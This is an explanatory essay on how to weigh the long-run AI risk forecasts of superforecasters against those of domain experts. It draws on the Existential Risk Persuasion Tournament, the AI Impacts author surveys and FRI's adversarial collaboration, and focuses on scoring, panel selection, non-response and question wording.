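# Weighing superforecasters against experts on long-run AI risk

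## Two panels, one question about 2100

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same future events, and the organisers score their forecasts as the outcomes become known. In the 2010s the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran large tournaments with US government funding, as the Good Judgment Project, and found that some participants kept beating the rest. These participants, who became known as superforecasters, are generalists. They earned the name on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be or whether protests would break out in a given country. Most of those questions resolved within a year or two.

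Superforecasters and domain experts have since given probabilities for a very different kind of question, whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The organisers recruited the domain experts for their knowledge of AI or its risks, not for any measured accuracy at forecasting. The experts' probabilities are several times higher than the superforecasters'.

The main evidence for this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger. FRI treated each group as a panel, collecting its members' forecasts and summarising them by the median, the value with half the forecasts above it and half below.

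| Event by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | nearly the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI and nuclear rows give figures for specialists in those subjects, while the last two rows include experts from every field. Most of these figures appear in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a long interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. The all-causes medians also appear in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

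At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% for extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes. The AI experts' median for AI extinction was also 6% at the start of the tournament, before they had talked to anyone. The 12% is the least certain of the four AI figures, because FRI has elsewhere described the experts' number for AI catastrophe as around four times the superforecasters', which would put it nearer 9%. Either way, the experts' number is clearly higher than the superforecasters'.

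The asteroid row is evidence against Karger's earlier idea that experts might be more alarmed about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. The two panels gave almost the same estimates for natural hazards, where the historical record supplies a base rate, a count of how often such events have happened before. They disagreed about AI and nuclear war, where no such count exists.

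### What the tournament asked, and how

FRI counted an event as a "catastrophe" if it killed a tenth or more of humanity within five years, and as "extinction" if it ended the species or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Karger says that his team spent about six months on definitions like these, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to the death of everyone. A future in which AI systems permanently take control from humans but leave most of them alive counts as neither catastrophe nor extinction, although many people who worry about AI fear that outcome.

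The definition also helps explain why the extinction numbers are so much lower than the catastrophe numbers. Forecasters on several teams argued that killing nearly everyone is much harder logistically than killing a very large number of people. Around two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to isolated tribes. An AI system with no reason to hunt them down would probably leave more than 5,000 survivors.

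FRI usually counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 participants, though one of its summaries reverses the two numbers. The experts covered several fields, so the AI medians come from far fewer than 89 people. Only about 20 AI experts answered the AI questions in a survey after the tournament.

Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. FRI asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and collected more than five million words of them.

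FRI offered money for both good arguments and good forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Accuracy on the distant questions was harder to reward, since FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay participants. It used a substitute called intersubjective accuracy, in which forecasters also predicted what the other participants would say and FRI rewarded those who came closest.

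All the forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Four months of argument

Most of the debate on AI was about how fast the technology would progress, whether developers could align it with human values, and whether people would hand it control of important systems. The superforecasters expected advanced AI, but later than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. They expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts expected this by 2038.

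The panels disagreed much more about what the technology would lead to. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The survey after the tournament points the same way. Participants forecast the chance of extinction by 2100, supposing that AI able to replace human labour fully and cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% without the supposition, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the supposition reduced the ratio between the panels' medians only from about nine to six, and it widened the gap in percentage points.

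*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially moved the other group's views. The apparent exceptions are all forecasts of extinction. Karger mentions some convergence on extinction from AI, by 2050 and by 2100, and on extinction from any cause. For AI by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times higher, down from twelve times.

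Karger is wary of this result. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months reading what the others wrote. News during the tournament may also have changed the experts' forecasts. A reader commenting under FRI's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to drop out, their median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

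Some participants blamed the format for how little views changed. One recalled working alongside a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies to his notes, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster answered that this was one man's opinion, and the two got no further.

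Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation, that people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, especially on questions too distant for them to be proved wrong. If they had revised their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, they ought to have converged at least somewhat after four months of it. Karger and colleagues also note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The second observation seems to be stronger support, because the first is also what one would expect from someone who sincerely thinks the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet.

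### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's track record is the set of their scored results on questions that have resolved. The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% and sees the event happen scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails to happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way. A single score is mostly luck, so organisers average over many questions.

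A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and more when the probabilities are smaller.

The horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, also differs. It was at most a couple of years for the questions that made the superforecasters' reputation, but it is 78 years for a question about 2100 asked in 2022.

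The XPT's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will be about 0.0005 and 0.0144, so the superforecasters will have the better (lower) score. If one does happen, the scores will be about 0.96 and 0.77, and the experts will do better. But even if 12% were exactly the right probability, there would be an 88% chance that the superforecasters got the better score, so one outcome cannot settle which of these two small probabilities was more sensible.

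Many outcomes could show which panel's forecasts were more accurate. Suppose the two extinction medians, 3% and 0.38%, were forecasts for each of a hundred independent, equally likely events. If 3% were right, the chance of none happening would be about 5%. If 0.38% were right, it would be about 68%. Seeing none of them happen would therefore be decent evidence for the lower figure. But human extinction by 2100 is a single event, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

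### Why the choice cannot wait for 2100

The XPT's earlier deadlines do little to show which panel is right, because both panels expect an uneventful 2030. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by then at one in a million. People have to decide now how much to spend on reducing the risk and what to forbid, and their decisions can depend on which panel they use. A tenth of the present world population is about 800 million people. The experts' 12% chance of losing that many comes to 96 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 2.13% chance comes to 17 million. Matt Clancy, an economist who studied whether faster science is worth its dangers, found that much of his answer depended on which XPT panel he used.

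Karger advises running the analysis with both sets of numbers. If the conclusion is the same either way, there is no need to choose between the two sets, and if it changes, one should be uncertain about the conclusion. This advice is sound but incomplete, because a government considering a bill must still vote for or against it, even when the conclusion is uncertain.

He also warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the panels. FRI put the same questions to members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. When FRI then showed them the probabilities of some known rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some of them were picking the lowest number on offer, so there's no particular reason to trust the new figure. But FRI had not yet tried the experiment on either panel when Karger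 gave the interview, and it's hard to be sure that the panels' medians would stay the same.

Some critics conclude that policymakers should not use such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasts of this kind as an academic exercise and as a possible aid to companies. It objects to using them to justify burdensome public measures, such as restrictions on openly released models, to the people affected. It is fair to demand a justification that a sceptic could accept. But policymakers who drop the numbers still have to judge how big the risks are, and dismissing the risks is also a judgement of their size. Karger points out that lawmakers who debate these risks already assume that they are big enough to matter, usually without saying how big.

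Anyone using the panels can examine who took part and what the gap between their medians means without waiting for the outcome. A median describes only the people who answered, and the XPT's experts were volunteers. The choice of participants also affects the gap between medians. The Forecasting Research Institute later assembled 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned side gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%, a far wider gap than the XPT's, as that selection made likely.

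The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two panels equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

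The remaining option is pooling, which combines several probabilities into one by a stated rule. The ordinary average of 12% and 2.13% is about 7%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 5%. Both rules give the panels equal weight, and that choice needs to be justified.

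## Checking how each panel was chosen

A panel's median describes the people who answered, but it may not describe anyone else, depending on where the organisers looked for members and who declined. The sampling frame is the list or population from which organisers draw or invite people. There are five common ways to form a panel from it.

| How people join | Whose opinions the median can describe | Example |
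|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a list | Everyone on the list, if most of those drawn reply | A good national poll |
| Invitation to a whole defined field | Everyone in the field, if those who reply resemble those who don't | A survey of all authors at leading AI conferences |
| Selection by past accuracy | High scorers who agreed to take part | The XPT's superforecasters |
| Nomination or open application | The participants | The XPT's experts |
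| Selection by view | The participants, whose disagreement the organisers arranged | FRI's 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI |

A pollster who draws 1,000 names at random from a long list, and gets an answer from everyone drawn, can estimate what share of the list holds some opinion to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time. But if most people on the list misjudge a risk, a perfect random sample will reproduce their mistake. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio. Even perfect samples of both groups would not show which was right.

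It matters little that the superforecasters don't represent any wider group, because the case for listening to them rests on their record. The case for experts usually combines two claims, that these particular people know the subject and that their whole field is worried. Supporting the second claim requires a representative panel.

### The tournament's two panels

To find experts for the XPT, FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. FRI then offered places to those who seemed to have the most expertise.

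The expert panel had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and 9 in climate, plus 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. These add up to 80, so of FRI's two conflicting counts, the one with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters is right.

The "experts" ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students and think-tank generalists. Eight of the 14 biological-risk experts were graduate students, according to one of FRI's summaries. AI experts were by far the largest group and climate experts the smallest, although the blogger Scott Alexander used climatologists and nuclear policy experts as his examples of domain experts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

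About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 44% of the experts had also spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

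FRI did not pick these experts for their views, but recruiting where it did still selected partly by view. Organisations that work on existential risk mostly employ people who think it is worth working on. A machine-learning researcher who finds the idea silly will rarely have a job at one, and probably won't answer an advertisement for a four-month tournament about it either.

The experts may still be right. Some of them presumably took up the work because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, as one would hope of an expert. Others may have been worried first and studied the subject afterwards, and the recruitment records don't show which experts belong to which group. FRI warned that its volunteers could not be taken as representative of the experts in each field, but this warning is easily lost when people quote the 3% median for AI extinction as what "AI experts" believe.

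One reader of the results suggested that temperament also affected who took part. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, so joining another was normal for them. For the experts, it was a strange commitment on top of a job, and those who made it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone this century. A participant replied that they had kept going because they had promised to, because they wanted to see more forecasting in the world, and for the money. This is only one person's account, and the suggestion remains a guess. FRI could test part of it by comparing the first forecasts of participants who left with those of participants who stayed.

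At the dropout rates given earlier, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, about 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters would have remained at the end. If the AI specialists left at the same rate as other experts, about 16 of them remained.

Medians from so few people vary a good deal by chance. If 20 experts were a random draw from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the sixth-lowest answer to the fifteenth-lowest. In FRI's confidence intervals for its medians on extinction from any cause, the upper end was about twice the lower end for the superforecasters, about three times for the domain experts, and about five times for the small group of general risk experts. The superforecasters' median on that question was 1% and the domain experts' was 6%, so chance in the draw is unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals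 don't include the larger uncertainty that comes from who signed up and who stayed.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) as part of a package on the XPT report. Its evaluators wanted more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal later had an AI model compare the report with the journal version. According to that comparison, FRI had not added the statistics the evaluators wanted.

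The superforecasters chose to take part too. FRI recruited them together with Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs such forecasters, and the panel consists only of those willing to spend months writing about existential risk. Superforecasters who consider such questions unanswerable may well have stayed away, and it's hard to say whether their absence raised or lowered the median.

Selecting people for accuracy in some other way might also have produced a different estimate. One reader noted that three of the forecasters Alexander had singled out for doing well in his yearly contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. They were the group Samotsvety, the site Metaculus and Peter Wildeford. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample, noticed by someone whose own estimates were also high. Still, it shows that good forecasters and the XPT's superforecasters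 are different populations.

### Inviting a whole field

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, tried to write to everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They offered each person $50 and sent several reminders, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied.

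Once AI Impacts has chosen the venues, nobody has to judge who counts as an expert, and anyone can check the list. But the list is made up of people who wrote papers for those venues, so it leaves out economists, security specialists and others who know something about what AI might do to society. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that the respondents are not unusually good at forecasting. Some selection happens long before any invitation goes out, because people who expect a technology to go nowhere seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

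The fourth edition came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Since nearly a quarter of those who replied were invited by mistake, many of those who didn't reply probably were too, so the response rate among eligible people is uncertain. Staff at the leading AI companies, who have seen the newest systems, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

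FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries harder to reach prominent experts of the kind policymakers would consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside the general public. FRI also puts the questions to superforecasters. A mass mailing can easily miss prominent experts. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average. But prominence is a matter of judgement, and a panel chosen for it cannot represent the whole field. Where LEAP and AI Impacts disagree, it may partly be because LEAP's median comes from well-known people in several professions, while AI Impacts surveyed ordinary authors of AI papers.

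### How non-response distorts a survey

Suppose a field has 1,000 members and 100 of them (10%) are highly worried about AI. If 30% of the worried members and 15% of the others reply to a survey, the organisers get 30 replies from the worried and 135 from the others. The worried then make up 18% of respondents, nearly double their share of the field. Surveying a field ten times as large, with the same response rates, would bring in 300 and 1,350 replies, and the worried would still make up 18%.

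More generally, let *p* be the worried people's true share of the field and *r* their response rate divided by everyone else's. Their share of the respondents is

*q* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*),

and someone who knows *q* and is willing to guess *r* can work backwards with

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), people disagreed about *r*, the ratio of the response rate among researchers worried about AI risk to the rate among the rest. One commenter thought that a 15% response rate made the results on risk close to worthless. The commenter argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk and so may never have opened the survey, and added that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated how large the effect could be. About 40% of respondents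 had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried people were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be around 20%. He found a ratio of three, or even two, implausible, because the invitation had only mentioned progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and a ratio of that size in either direction would put the true share at roughly 30% or 50%.

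Christiano's range seems reasonable, and it doesn't undermine his main conclusion that a substantial minority of the field takes the danger seriously. The medians are more sensitive to who replied. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. If these respondents had been 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only about half of the field, and the field's median would be close to falling below 5%.

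The newer edition has the same problem. According to Portfolio, the median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 41%. The doubling of the median also exaggerates the change in opinion. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the version. Because people like round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when rather few have changed their minds.

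AI Impacts did more than most survey organisers to check for this kind of bias. Using public information, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66% and people in Asia 84%. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the gap for industry.

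Still, correcting for these differences would not change much. Respondents in industry and academia had the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall figure. But this kind of comparison can only detect bias linked to job, sex or region. Of two academics of the same age in the same country, one may reply and the other not because they hold different views about AI.

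AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a more direct test. It looks only at people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, because someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to fill in a survey out of passion for it. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence against the theory that committed worriers produced the result, though it can't exclude a milder bias among people with a vague unease. It also raises the question of how much weight to give an estimate from someone who has hardly thought about the matter. Christiano considered this a much larger complication than non-response.

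People who had thought about it more had a somewhat higher median, 9%. The difference is far wider in another table in the paper, where 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%, because they would mean that almost nobody who had given it a moderate amount of thought did so.

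About 95% of those who answered at least one survey question reached the end, and respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer on human extinction would still be 5% if everyone who left or skipped that question had been among the least worried. Of those who looked at the questions, around 15% left without answering any, but human extinction was not mentioned until the third page.

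We have little evidence about the people who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts asked them why, and 12 answered. Two of the 12 wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, like campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. The obvious next step is to pay a random subset much more and see whether their answers differ. Grace offered $100 in 2023 and, if anything, fewer people replied, so the payment might have to be considerably larger.

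### When the wording makes the gap

Two surveys can also get different results because they asked different questions, and the wording and the respondents often change together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, a 2026 study, put a question adapted from AI Impacts to the audience of an event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges to choose from where the researchers had typed a number, and asked more than two years later. These two figures alone are not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

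AI Impacts can separate the effect of a question's wording from differences between respondents, because it gives different versions of the question to random subsets of the same group. In 2023, one subset estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another subset estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. A similar group gave the same two medians in 2022. Describing a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

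Answers about dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but for every occupation the year was 2116. For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They also found that the 50% point for tasks was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year.

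The largest effect on record is the drop mentioned earlier, in which the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, taken from a sample of college graduates, fell from 2% to one in 30 million. FRI had asked for an answer of the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and had given examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

Readers disagreed about which change caused the result. Some thought it was the use of odds, since people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Others thought it was the examples, which were all very unlikely events. An experiment could test the two explanations separately by asking for odds after everyday examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

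This effect may undermine the panels' numbers. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to handling probabilities. One reader replied that, with an effect of six orders of magnitude, it could be a hundred times weaker among experts and still change their estimates drastically.

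AI Impacts offers several replies in defense of its respondents. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain this way. Many others gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of those were mistakes. People who have thought about AI for longer have had more chances to compare it with other rare dangers, yet they don't give lower numbers. These are decent arguments, but the last is weaker than it looks because people who already think the risk is large are more likely to keep thinking about it.

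Format is a poor explanation for the gap between the XPT's panels. Both panels answered the same questions in the same form, so format could have produced the gap only by affecting one panel much more than the other. The panels' near agreement on asteroids is evidence against such a difference. Format matters more for taking either panel's number literally or comparing an XPT median with one from another survey.

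The XPT's 3% and the AI Impacts 5%, for instance, come from different questions. AI Impacts asked about extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment, so its question could cover the kind of AI takeover that FRI's definitions leave out. Two of the question's three versions had no deadline. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

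Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This seems to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. Even with perfect samples, it would not contradict the AI Impacts results, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about disinformation, which is nearer and more likely.

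Sometimes survey results are misreported. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected it after a reader's criticism, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can be very different. Every expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and still think another scenario more likely.

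### What to look up before comparing two panels

- **The frame.** Find the list or the places that the organisers recruited from, and who could not have been on it. For AI panels, check for staff of the leading companies.
- **The count at each stage.** This means how many people the organisers invited, how many replied, and how many answered the question at hand. For the XPT's AI experts the last number is about 20 in the follow-up survey, however many participants the tournament had.
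- **What people knew when they agreed.** An invitation to a survey on "progress in AI" and an advertisement for a tournament on existential risk attract different people. Payment matters here too.
- **Who left.** If the organisers collected an early forecast, see whether the people who dropped out had given different answers from those who stayed.
- **The exact question.** Compare the event, the deadline, any conditions, the form of the answer and any examples that came with it.
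- **The date of the answers.** The XPT's forecasts are from 2022, and those in the AI Impacts edition of September 2026 are from December 2024.
- **The answers around the median.** If half the panel is only just above a round number, a modest difference in who replied can move the median to the next one.

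## Reading a gap between groups recruited to disagree

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a format in which opponents work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely debated it with 11 who thought it quite likely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call the two groups "sceptics" and "concerned".

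The concerned camp's final median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, almost 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For extinction in the XPT, the ratio between the expert and superforecaster panels was only about eight. FRI chose the 2023 study's participants for how strongly they disagreed, so the larger ratio is not evidence that experts and superforecasters had moved much further apart within months.

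### Two camps and eight weeks

FRI chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and whose reasoning and manner had impressed its staff or the other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other camp, FRI looked for people it expected to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. It also received referrals from the effective altruism community. Rosenberg and colleagues class all 11 people in this camp as domain experts.

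The main question was slightly broader than the XPT's question on extinction. An "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Like the XPT's definitions, this one leaves out an AI takeover that most people survive. It also leaves out a collapse from which civilisation later recovers.

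Participants debated on an online forum and wrote out reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and suggested questions that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics were also assigned a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them attended three question sessions with AI-risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

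### How recruitment can produce a gap

Imagine a single population of people who have all thought about AI risk, with a wide spread of opinions and no division into types. The spread is easiest to describe with the logarithm of the odds. If *p* is a probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% means odds of 1 to 99, whose base-10 logarithm is about −2. Suppose the logarithms of everyone's odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The median member then gives about 1%, and roughly two thirds give between 0.1% and 9%.

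An organiser now recruits one group from people below 1% and another from people above 10%. The low group comes from the bottom half of the population, so its median is about a quarter of the way up the whole distribution. That is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, a logarithm of −2.67, or 0.21%. Only about 15% of the population is above 10%, and the median of that group is 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, a logarithm of −0.55, or 22%.

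The high group's median is about a hundred times the low group's, though everyone came from the same population. The 35% of people who hold views between 1% and 10% never get an invitation. Other cut-offs would give other gaps:

| Whom the organiser invites | Median of low group | Median of high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% and above 1% | 0.21% | 4.5% | about 20 |
| Below 1% and above 10% | 0.21% | 22% | about 100 |
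| Below 0.1% and above 25% | 0.04% | 42% | over 1,000 |

All these numbers are invented, but they are fairly close to the real ones. With a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the middle row would have medians of about 0.16% and 27%, while FRI's camps began with medians of 0.10% and 25%. The real cut-offs were not perfectly strict, since one sceptic began as high as 3% and one concerned participant as low as 4%.

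The width of the gap between the 2023 camps is no evidence of whether superforecasters and experts think differently, because the camps would have been far apart either way. The XPT is better evidence that they do, because FRI did not sort its two panels by their answers, except indirectly through where it recruited the experts.

The design also makes it impossible to separate the effects of camp (sceptical or concerned) from those of type (superforecaster or expert). Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while FRI counted all the concerned participants as experts. If the sceptics distrust a certain kind of argument, it may be because they are superforecasters or because they put the risk below 1%. The study had no concerned superforecasters to compare them with, and the two sceptical experts are too few to help much. Even forecasting skill doesn't divide the camps neatly, since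 several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions.

A study meant to separate the two would need a reasonable number of people in each of the four combinations, including superforecasters who think the risk is high. Such superforecasters may be hard to find, but the XPT's forecasts would be a place to look.

### The small movement between April and May

| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
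|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly towards each other. But the sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it's not clear that they moved in either direction as a group. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Among the concerned, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

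Most of the six did not credit the sceptics for their lower forecasts. Three pointed to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public debate had shifted and a slowdown of AI research seemed more feasible. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. If their own accounts are right, outside news explains at least half of the downward revisions.

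Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because part of what made the first answer extreme was temporary, like a mood or a recent article. Suppose everyone in the imaginary population answers twice, and the logarithms of their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9. If the organiser selects people by their first answer, the high group's median falls from 22% to about 19% the second time without any argument or news, while the low group's median hardly changes.

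Regression to the mean would produce a result much like FRI's, but it's probably not the main cause. FRI chose the sceptics by their 2022 forecasts and the concerned participants by what it expected them to say, and it selected no one by their April 2023 forecasts. Most of the regression should therefore have happened before the study's first forecast. Regression could explain a fall between April and May only if whatever had made people's views unusually extreme lasted until April and then faded.

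The sceptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours against 31 for the concerned participants. FRI had asked for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid by the hour for up to ten, so both medians were within the range, but the sceptics' was near the top. After the XPT, some readers had suspected that superforecasters dismissed AI risk because they had never properly studied the case for it. Eighty hours, with set reading and access to specialists, is a decent test of that suspicion. The project was a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that worried experts rarely spend time with thoughtful sceptics, because the concerned participants put in fewer hours.

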